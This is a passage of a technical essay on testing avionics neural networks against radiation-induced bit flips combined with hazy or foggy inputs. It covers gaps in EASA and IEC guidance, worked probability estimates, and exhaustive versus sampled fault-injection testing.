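None of these documents is known to require a test in which the input and the processor are both corrupted. EASA's 2026 summary covers robustness, data drift and cyber threats but not radiation, and its 2021 radiation bulletin doesn't mention neural networks. Both texts refer to the safety assessment of the whole aircraft, where the two subjects can be considered together. IEC's *Process management for avionics* (2013), part of the international standard on radiation in avionics, also treats its results as evidence for certification at a higher level. However, an engineer could complete both analyses without testing how the network processes a foggy image when a bit flips.

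Treating the problems separately would be reasonable if both were rare and neither affected the other. But in the earlier example with sensitive memory, the chance that a weight flipped during an eight-hour cruise was about 6 percent. If the computer doesn't reload the weights and 2 percent of approaches are hazy, about one approach in 800 has both a flipped weight and haze.

Haze can also make a flipped weight more harmful. Suppose 1 percent of flips change the decision on clear images and 5 percent on hazy ones. A team that injected faults only on clear images would expect a flipped weight to cause a wrong decision on one in 83,000 approaches that are also hazy, but the true figure would be one in 17,000.

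Bad weather and radiation together can defeat protections that work against each one alone. If radiation flips a bit in the part of the network that predicts uncertainty, the network could send the navigation filter a wrong position in fog with a small error estimate. Comparing the outputs of two processors that hold separate copies of the weights would catch this.

For a small network, engineers could test every combination of one flipped weight bit and one listed input. Each network in Christensen and colleagues' turning system has about 675,000 bits in its weights and 53,792 possible inputs, which makes 36 billion combinations. If each test took 20 microseconds, one desktop processor would need about eight and a half days per network, or 340 days for all 40, though several computers could share the work. Engineers would then know which bits can change an advisory and therefore need the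 most protection.

The landing network's weights contain about 79 million bits, and nobody can list every input it might receive, so engineers can test only a sample of faults and inputs. They could replay foggy approaches in a closed-loop simulator, flip one random bit in the weights during each run, and record whether the aircraft leaves its permitted path. If 3,000 independent runs produced no failures, they could claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 for that simulated fog and that kind of fault.
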